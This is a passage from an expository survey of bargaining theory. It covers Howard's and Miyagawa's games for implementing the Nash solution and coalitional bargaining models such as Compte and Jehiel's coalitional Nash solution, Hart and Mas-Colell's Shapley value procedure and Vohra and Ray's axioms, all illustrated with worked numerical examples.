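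A smaller difficulty arises when the gain is not continuously divisible. Maurya (2015), in *Multilateral Bargaining with Discrete Surplus*, finds that the exit game then has many equilibria and severe inefficiency if the players are patient. The proof for larger groups starts by assuming that two players can sustain only one division, but as we saw, patient players can sustain more than one when they divide a dollar in whole cents.

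### Offers that the others can't see

B could work out the value of refusing only because he knew what A had offered C. Refusing is worth 0.321 to B if C leaves with 0.321, and 0.379 if C leaves with 0.2. When A tells each responder only their own share, the least B will accept depends on what he believes about C's share.

In equilibrium his belief is correct. But if A makes him an unexpected offer, he has to guess whether she has also changed C's. If she offers him less than he expected, he might conclude that C is getting less too, and that he could win more by holding out. Equilibrium puts little restriction on such guesses, so different guesses can support different divisions.

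In *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information*, Baliga and Serrano (1995) analysed a procedure in which responders see only their own shares when they answer and learn the full proposal afterwards. They allowed responders to be optimistic after an unexpected offer. There is only one equilibrium agreement when delay greatly reduces the value of agreeing, but there are a great many when it reduces that value only slightly. Sustaining them doesn't require Shaked's elaborate rewards, since each responder can reject any cut in their own share. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, Baliga and Serrano (2001) added partial agreements and still found several outcomes. One of their applications is joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of several defendants. If she settles with one defendant on confidential terms,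 the others have to guess how much that settlement will reduce what they owe.

The exit game therefore suits negotiations over money that already exists, where each person can settle separately and everyone sees the terms. Several heirs dividing a bank balance would come close, provided the executor can pay one heir before the others sign. Even then, B could reject his own settlement but couldn't block a payment to C, which would reduce what is left for him. Countries negotiating a common budget don't normally give up the power to block each other's settlements.

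### Howard's game

All these procedures lead to the Nash solution only in the limit. An arbitrator who has decided in favour of the product rule might want to reach it exactly, and she could do so by calculation if she knew the players' utilities. If she has to ask, they have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to take risks. In 1992, J. V. Howard designed a game for two players that avoids the question:

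- A names a division y.
- B names a division x and a probability p.
- A lottery ends the talks in disagreement with probability 1 − p.
- If the talks survive, A chooses between x for certain and a second lottery, which gives y with probability p and disagreement otherwise.

The arbitrator only has to know the possible divisions and run the lotteries. To see why the players end up at the Nash solution, measure utilities from disagreement and start at the end. A chooses x if u_A(x) is at least p × u_A(y). B wants p to be high, so that the talks survive, but a higher p obliges him to offer A more. His best choice makes her just willing to take x, which means that p = u_A(x)/u_A(y). His own expected utility is then

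p × u_B(x) = u_A(x) × u_B(x)/u_A(y).

A has already fixed the denominator, so B maximises the Nash product even though he cares only about his own payoff. His only constraint is that p can't be above 1.

Suppose they divide $100, A's utility is the number of dollars she gets, and B's is the square root of the number he gets. The Nash solution gives A $66.67, as in the earlier examples. The table shows what happens after three different opening moves.

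| A's share in the division she names | B's reply | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 for A, p = 1 | 60 | 6.32 |
| $66.67 | $66.67 for A, p = 1 | 66.67 | 5.77 |
| $75 | $66.67 for A, p = 0.889 | 59.26 | 5.13 |

If A asks for too little, B agrees. If she asks for too much, he still offers her $66.67 but exposes both of them to a risk of breakdown. She therefore names $66.67 herself, and no lottery takes place. The calculation resembles Zeuthen's because B's reply tests whether A would risk breakdown to get her larger demand.

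The game works only if someone enforces the lottery, even though it may destroy a good agreement. After A names $75 and B sets p at 0.889, both would prefer to cancel the lottery and sign the deal B has just proposed. If they could cancel it, A would have no reason to moderate her opening demand. *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution* (Duman and Trockel, 2016) obtains the Nash solution exactly from a modified version of Rubinstein's alternating offers, which is closer to ordinary bargaining, but also only for two players.

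### Designed games for other rules and larger groups

Similar games also lead to rival rules, which weakens Howard's result as evidence for the product rule. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, Miyagawa (2002) proposed a single four-stage design for a family of rules, using utilities that run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at a player's best outcome.

The first player announces a pair of numbers, (p₁, p₂). The second player can agree or announce another pair, which under the product rule must have the same product. If the second player agrees, they make the next move; otherwise the first player does. Whoever moves next can either quit and get their best outcome with the probability given by the corresponding number, or propose an agreement. The other player can accept the proposal or claim their own best outcome with the other probability.

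In Howard's example, the pair (0.667, 0.577) corresponds to $66.67 for A and $33.33 for B. If A proposes that division, B is indifferent between accepting it and taking a 57.7% chance of the whole $100. To implement a different rule, the arbitrator changes only the condition on the second pair. Requiring it to have the same sum as the first pair is meant to implement the relative utilitarian rule, and requiring it to have the same smaller number is meant to implement the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

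Hagiwara (2020), in *Subgame-perfect implementation of bargaining solutions*, found an error in Miyagawa's main theorem and constructed two other games that achieve its aim. Peitler points out that these results, like Miyagawa's, concern two players. Samejima (2005), in *A Note on Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, extended Miyagawa's design to larger groups, and so to the n-player Nash solution, but did so fifteen years before Hagiwara corrected the error.

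*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives a much more general result that doesn't depend on this design. When the outcome includes at least one private good, such as money, a game with no more than three stages can implement almost any rule. But the game is less natural. According to Peitler, each player must report every player's entire utility function, whereas Howard's players only name divisions and a probability.

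The games need several stages because a one-shot game can't implement the Nash solution, at least if we accept every Nash equilibrium. Vartiainen gives a short argument. Suppose A and B divide one unit, both have utilities equal to their shares, and some one-shot game has an equilibrium that gives each of them half. Now suppose A becomes more cautious, so that anything beyond a third of the unit adds very little to her utility. The Nash solution then gives her a third. But caution only makes lotteries less attractive, so any lottery she used to find no better than a certain half is still no better, and she still has no profitable deviation. The even split is therefore still an equilibrium, so the game doesn't implement the product rule.

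Vartiainen proves that no rule satisfying Pareto optimality and symmetry avoids this problem. If the arbitrator accepts a tiny probability of a random outcome, the problem disappears, but for Nash's rule no more than for any other rule that gives both players more than disagreement. The game that achieves this relies on a contest in which the player who names the larger whole number gets the outcome she wants, and Vartiainen himself calls the game unreasonable.

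### Implementing a rule and predicting an outcome

Implementing a rule means finding a game whose equilibria coincide with the rule's choices, whatever the players' utilities are. Such a game is useful to someone who has already chosen the rule and can make people play it. To predict what people will agree on when nobody imposes the game on them, we also need a reason to think that their negotiation resembles it.

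Serrano doesn't think the two tasks differ by whether there is a planner, since the players could design the game themselves. But he is reluctant to call a game the "foundation" of a solution, because a small change in the game's rules can change the outcome. He thinks that word fits the axioms better, while the games show which kinds of negotiation lead to which solution. Vartiainen suggests judging a game by whether it is simple or resembles one people really use, but wonders whether finding a good game is any easier than finding a good rule.

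One difference between the games may help with prediction. In Rubinstein's game and the exit game, when δ is close to 1, players only compare an equilibrium offer with a counter-offer very near it. In Moulin's game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a player who refuses gets a chance to dictate the outcome, so each player's best possible result affects the deal. Serrano connects this difference with Nash's remark that his independence axiom excludes "action at a distance". If a union's realistic alternative to today's wage offer is a slightly different offer tomorrow, the bargaining is closer to the first kind of game. If refusing would send the dispute to an arbitrator who might grant one side everything it wants, the most that each side could win affects the bargaining.

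## What happens when smaller groups can make their own agreements?

So far, only the group of all players could produce a gain. Suppose A, B and C can divide one unit if all three agree, but A and B can divide 0.8 units without C. No other pair or single player can produce anything. Each player's utility equals their share.

The product rule still gives everyone a third, because it depends only on what all three can achieve together and what each gets if nobody agrees. But A and B would each do better by leaving C out and taking 0.4. This can't happen with two players, since the only smaller groups are individual players.

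An agreement is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by leaving and dividing what it can produce alone. In this example, the core contains every division of the whole unit that gives A and B at least 0.8 between them, so C can get at most 0.2. The core excludes equal shares but allows many other divisions, including both (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) for A, B and C.

One way to choose among them is to pick the division in the core with the largest Nash product. C then gets the full 0.2 and the other two get 0.4 each. The product is 0.032, compared with 0.037 for equal shares. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, gave this rule its name and showed how it can result from bargaining.

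### Leaving the third player out

In Compte and Jehiel's game, a randomly chosen player proposes a group to join and a division of what that group can produce. If all its members accept, the group forms and the game ends. Otherwise, a proposer is drawn again in the next round. In the case considered here, the players use stationary strategies and are equally likely to propose.

If all three always proposed the whole group, each could expect a third. A would then have to offer B and C δ/3 each. Including C adds 0.2 to what A can divide, but A must give C δ/3, so A does better to leave C out when δ is above 0.6. Equal shares are therefore an equilibrium outcome only if the players are fairly impatient, whereas in the earlier games shares approached equality as the players became more patient.

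When δ is above 0.6, A and B sometimes include C and sometimes don't. They are willing to do either only if C accepts exactly 0.2, the amount C adds. C accepts so little because a player who refuses may be left out of the next proposal.

| δ | Expected payoff of A and of B | Expected payoff of C | Probability that C is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.381 | 0.222 | 8% |
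| 0.99 | 0.398 | 0.202 | 1% |
| limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The limit is the coalitional Nash solution. Even as the risk of exclusion approaches zero, it keeps C's payoff down to 0.2, because a very patient player would demand more if there were no risk.

Okada (2014), in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, reviews when players still share equally. When players can transfer utility freely and are equally likely to propose, patient players form the whole group and share equally if and only if no smaller group produces more per person. Here A and B produce 0.4 per person, compared with 1/3 for the whole group, so the condition fails. If they could produce only 0.6 together, or 0.3 each, their option to make a separate agreement would not affect the outcome. The same condition applies if whoever rejects an offer proposes next.

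When players have unequal chances of proposing, their payoffs are proportional to those chances, as in a weighted Nash solution, provided that this division is in the core. If A and B each made 40% of the proposals and C made 20%, they would agree on 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without ever leaving C out.

Compte and Jehiel's theorem also covers cases where the equal division is outside the core. It assumes that the whole group produces more than any smaller group and that only one group can form. If a stationary equilibrium becomes efficient as the players grow more patient, its payoffs approach the coalitional Nash solution. But such an equilibrium doesn't always exist, even when the core is not empty.

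Okada applies the same kind of analysis to an employer and two identical workers. The employer can produce 0.8 with one worker and 1 with both, while the workers can produce nothing without the employer. In the limit, the employer gets 0.6 and each worker gets 0.2, which is what a worker adds when the other is already employed. At δ = 0.9, one worker is left unemployed about 28% of the time, even though hiring both would produce more.

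### When the core is empty

Now suppose that any two of A, B and C can produce 0.8. For an agreement to be in the core, each pair would have to receive at least 0.8. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 2.4, which counts each player twice, so the three players would need at least 1.2 between them, but they have only 1. Under any agreement, some pair could get more by breaking away, so the core is empty and the product can't be maximised within it.

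If δ is above 0.75, the random-proposer game has an equilibrium in which each proposer picks one of the other two at random and leaves the third with nothing. When players are very patient, the proposer gets about 0.533 and the partner 0.267, so a fifth of the possible gain is wasted.

They could all do better with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but nobody proposes this because the third player would refuse 0.1, since starting again gives everyone an expected payoff of 0.267. Okada (2000) explains the waste in a similar example this way in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*. His 2014 review describes the general n-player case with an empty core as an open problem.

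The waste depends on agreements being final. In another model that Okada reviews, an existing group can invite others to join, and its agreement stays in force unless all its members accept a new one. The n players then secure the whole gain within n − 1 rounds in every stationary equilibrium.

The possibility of further talks can also change the division. In *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions*, Gomes (1999) studies three players who can buy each other out and then continue bargaining. In the first example, A and B are the only pair that can produce 0.8. Once they have joined, they bargain with C over the remaining 0.2 and together get half of it. A and B end up with 0.45 each, and C gets 0.1.

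In general, a pair that can produce w gets w + (1 − w)/2, which is more than 2/3 when w is above 1/3. Gomes finds that the Nash solution still holds if every pair produces less than a third of the total. The limit was two thirds when groups couldn't continue bargaining. Forming a pair is more attractive here because A and B don't have to give up what C could add.

### How the remaining players respond

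In these examples, what a group can obtain doesn't depend on what everyone else does. That is often unrealistic. A country that abandons a pollution treaty benefits if the others keep cutting emissions, and a firm that abandons a cartel has to compete with the others.

Okada (2010), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, allows for these effects. A randomly chosen player proposes a group and a joint plan of action for its members. If they accept, the plan binds them and the remaining players continue to negotiate. After a rejection, negotiations end with a small probability. If they end, anyone not yet in a group acts independently. The disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium of the game these players then play.

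Okada looks for stationary equilibria in which all the players who haven't yet joined a group always agree to cooperate, even after an unexpected departure. As the risk of breakdown vanishes, any agreement in such an equilibrium approaches a weighted Nash solution, with weights equal to the players' chances of proposing. Apart from a technical condition, such an equilibrium exists exactly when no group could gain by leaving if the remaining players responded with the Nash solution of their own bargaining problem. Okada describes a solution that meets this requirement as being in the Nash core.

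His example is a three-person prisoner's dilemma. Everyone gets 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If one person defects, she gets 6 and the others get 0. If two defect, they get 3 each and the third gets −2.

Suppose player 3 leaves the agreement and commits to defecting. The other two would get 0 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting, so they defect. Player 3 also gets 1, which is less than the 2 she would get by staying, so she has no reason to leave. Two players who left together would do no better, because the third would defect as well. Full cooperation is therefore in the Nash core.

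Cooperation becomes harder to sustain if we lower the payoff when all three defect to −1 each. If player 3 leaves, the other two are now willing to make sacrifices to avoid that outcome. They do best to toss a coin to decide which of them cooperates, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. Player 3 gets 3, so she gains by leaving. Since any player can do this, the Nash core is empty.

### When a rejected proposer may drop out

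Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) uses a different procedure. A randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone still in the game, and it takes effect only if they all accept. If anyone refuses, the same players bargain again with probability ρ. Otherwise the proposer drops out and the rest bargain over what they can produce without that player.

In a pure bargaining problem, nobody can gain anything once one player has dropped out. The procedure is then the same as random-proposer bargaining with a risk of breakdown, and its stationary equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as ρ approaches 1.

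In our example, if A or B drops out, the other two have nothing to divide. If C drops out, A and B still have 0.8 to divide and can expect 0.4 each. The table shows the stationary proposals when ρ is 0.9.

| Proposer | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 |

A offers B 0.9 × 0.467 = 0.42, the value of continuing if A stays in the game. C has to offer B another 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, because B would still have a partner if C dropped out.

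The averages are the players' Shapley values. To find a player's Shapley value, we imagine the players joining one at a time, work out how much that player adds to what the group can produce, and average this over all possible orders. C adds 0.2 when joining last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so C's value is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that their procedure leads to the Shapley value whenever players can transfer utility freely. As ρ approaches 1, all three proposals approach the Shapley values.

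In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, C gets only a third of the 0.2 that C adds, whereas Compte and Jehiel's coalitional Nash solution gives C all of it. The difference is similar to that between a random breakdown and an outside option in two-player bargaining. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, A and B might be left with the pair's 0.8 whenever they refuse C's proposal, so any increase in it improves their position. In Compte and Jehiel's solution, the 0.8 is a minimum that A and B must receive together, and it has no effect if they would get that much anyway.

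Hart and Mas-Colell's players can't decide to leave as a group, so the Shapley value may lie outside the core. Ju and Vidal-Puga's *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* uses an example in which player 1 can produce 6 with either of the other two players, and all three together can't produce more. Player 1 is like a seller with one object, and the others are like buyers who would each pay up to 6 for it. The Shapley value gives the seller 4 and each buyer 1, so the seller and one buyer get 5 between them, but they could split 6 if they left together. Only the division that gives the seller everything is in the core, because if either buyer kept anything, the seller could do better with the other.

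The result also depends on players using stationary strategies. If players can respond to the history of the talks, the set of possible payoffs depends on ρ, as *Perfect equilibria of a model of n-person noncooperative bargaining* (1995) shows for transferable utility.

### Harsanyi's dividends

Harsanyi's extension of the Nash solution leads to the same division in our example by a different method. Every group that can produce something gives its members equal dividends, and each player's payoff is the sum of the dividends from all their groups. A and B first receive 0.4 each from their pair. The whole group has another 0.2 to distribute, so each of the three players gets 0.067 more.

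When players can't transfer utility one for one, Harsanyi assigns a weight to each player's utility. Each group's members must receive equal weighted dividends from it, and the final agreement must maximize the weighted sum of utilities. In a pure bargaining problem, only the whole group produces dividends, so the first requirement becomes equal weighted gains for all players. The two requirements together give the Nash solution.

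Harsanyi published this solution in 1963, and Shapley proposed another in 1969. Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen later proposed a third, called the consistent value. All three match the Nash solution in pure bargaining and the Shapley value when utility is transferable, but can differ in other games.

Ju and Vidal-Puga give an example in which A has coffee beans, B has water and C has sugar. A likes coffee better with sugar. Without C, A and B can have any utilities for which 2x_A + x_B is at most 1. With C, the three can have any utilities that add up to at most 1. No other group can produce anything, and we assume utilities can't be negative.

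| Solution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi (1963) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Shapley (1969) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maschler and Owen | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

All the weights are equal because the whole group can transfer utility one for one. Under Harsanyi's solution, A and B can each get a dividend of 1/3 without C, and all three share the remaining third.

Shapley's solution treats A and B as if they could also transfer utility one for one without C. Their largest possible total is 1, so C seems to add nothing. But they can reach that total only by giving everything to B, so it's doubtful that C should get nothing.

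The consistent value averages what each player adds over the six orders in which the players can join, based on what each group can actually achieve. If B joins first and A second, A can get at most 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for C. C gets nothing in the other five orders, so C's average is 1/12.

Hart and Mas-Colell's game leads to the consistent value. Ju and Vidal-Puga's game, in which nobody is excluded from further bargaining, leads to Shapley's 1969 solution. They say that finding a game that leads to Harsanyi's solution is an open question.

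### Threats that a group would carry out

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's axioms instead of his bargaining model. It describes a problem by its feasible agreements, its disagreement point, and the payoffs each smaller group could threaten to take for itself. A group's threat blocks an agreement if it would make every member of the group better off.

The axioms for this setting keep scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a mild version of Pareto optimality, and add continuity and a new axiom called expansion. The independence axiom applies only when some agreements disappear and all the threats stay the same. Together, these axioms require the rule to choose, among the agreements that no threat blocks, those with the largest weighted product of gains over the disagreement point. Requiring symmetry in pure bargaining problems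 makes the weights equal.

This product subtracts only the individual disagreement payoffs. A group's threat can rule out some agreements, but it doesn't affect how the remaining ones compare. The expansion axiom excludes rules that also subtract something for group threats.

The axiom concerns problems with just two agreements, x and y, neither of which is blocked. If the rule accepts x, it must still accept x after some change that multiplies each player's utilities from x and y by that player's own factor, greater than 1, and leaves the threats the same. In pure bargaining, scale invariance already guarantees this.

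Suppose three players can choose (3, 3, 1) or (2, 2, 4), and a rule subtracts 1 from each of the first two players' utilities because they could threaten to leave together. The products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the rule allows both outcomes. If all the utilities double, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, and the rule allows only the second. Vohra and Ray show that the same happens whatever factors above 1 we choose, so the rule violates the scale invariance axiom.

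Ray and Vohra consider the axiom natural and weak. But someone who wants to subtract group threats could reply that a fixed threat matters less when everyone's utilities grow, so the choice can reasonably change. The axiom does have a purpose, though. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ray and Vohra acknowledge that if they had simply assumed that blocked agreements were infeasible, their theorem would have been a modest generalisation of a 1980 result by Mamoru Kaneko.

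They then ask which threats are credible. They assume a group that leaves would divide its gains by the same rule, subject to credible threats from its own members. In our example, A and B would split their 0.8 equally, so their only credible threat is to take 0.4 each. This threat blocks an agreement only if the agreement gives each of them less than 0.4.

Giving either A or B 0.4 is therefore enough. The product is largest when the other two players split the remaining 0.6 equally, so the solution consists of two agreements, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). C gets more than in the core, and A and B get different amounts although their positions are identical.

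The obvious objection is that the player with 0.3, say B, could offer A 0.45 to leave with him, keeping 0.35 for himself, and both would gain. Vohra and Ray exclude this offer because A and B would have to divide their 0.8 equally once on their own. That requirement makes sense if everyone in the society follows the same rule of division, but it is less plausible for self-interested bargainers who can sign a binding contract before they leave. B can make this kind of offer in Compte and Jehiel's game.

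Limiting the threats also allows agreement when the core is empty. If every pair can produce 0.8, a solution gives any two players 0.4 each and the third 0.2. No pair can block such a division by splitting 0.8 equally, because every pair includes someone who already has 0.4. Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient solution always exists if players can transfer utility, their weights are the same in every group, and the whole group can produce at least as much as any two separate groups together.

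With equal weights, the proof starts with the group that produces the most per person and divides its output equally among its members. It repeats this with the remaining players until everyone has a share. Any other group includes someone who already gets at least as much as that group could give each of its members, so it can't make all of them better off. All the players together produce enough to cover these shares and can split anything left over.

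### A link with equality

Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray proposed a related solution, the egalitarian solution, in 1989. The players want an equal division but have to prevent groups from leaving, and a group that leaves must divide its gains by the same rule. One division is more equal than another with the same total if the poorest player gets at least as much, the two poorest together get at least as much, and so on, and at least one of these amounts is larger.

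When players can transfer utility and have equal weights, every agreement in Vohra and Ray's solution also belongs to Dutta and Ray's, because moving a little utility from a richer player to a poorer one raises the product of utilities. The two solutions coincide in the example, where C gets 0.3 because that is as close to equality as A and B's threat allows.

Vohra and Ray conclude that the product rule needn't mean that people should first set aside what they could get without an agreement and then share the rest. When groups can threaten to make their own agreements, the rule fits better with the principle of sharing the total as equally as possible while keeping everyone in the agreement. This interpretation requires that the players' payoffs be comparable, as they are with money.

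A group's payoff can also depend on what the others do after it leaves. In one example, three identical countries each get 3.46 from a joint pollution treaty. If one leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating with each other, getting 2.89 each instead of 2.67. The country that left benefits from their efforts and gets 3.50, which is more than it got under the treaty, so the treaty can't hold.

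A cartel of three identical firms has the opposite result. Suppose it earns a total profit of 36, or 12 for each firm. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, the firm that left would earn 16 and the others 8 each. But the other two would earn 9 each if they separated, so they would separate, and the firm that left would also earn 9. Since this is less than 12, the cartel survives.

### How much the pair's alternative matters

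Burguet and Caminal (2010), in *Simultaneous Nash Bargaining with Consistent Beliefs*, do subtract what smaller groups could obtain. They first predict what each of three players would get if only pairs could reach agreements, then use those payoffs as the disagreement point for all three. In our example, the disagreement point is (0.4, 0.4, 0), and the players share the remaining 0.2 equally. This matches the Shapley value here, but not in the example of the seller and two buyers, where competition between the buyers already gives the seller the full 6 in the pairwise talks.

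The table shows C's payoff under each approach for different amounts that A and B can produce together without C. The whole group still produces 1, and no other group produces anything.

| Approach | Pair produces 0.3 | Pair produces 0.6 | Pair produces 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ray | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| Compte and Jehiel | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| Gomes | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
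| Burguet and Caminal | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if A and B left. Compte and Jehiel's answer fits a contract that would exclude C for good, such as a joint bid with a deadline. Gomes's answer is more plausible if A and B could merge first and negotiate with C later, in which case even a fairly unproductive pair is worth forming. Hart and Mas-Colell's answer applies when nobody plans to leave but a player whose proposal fails might drop out.
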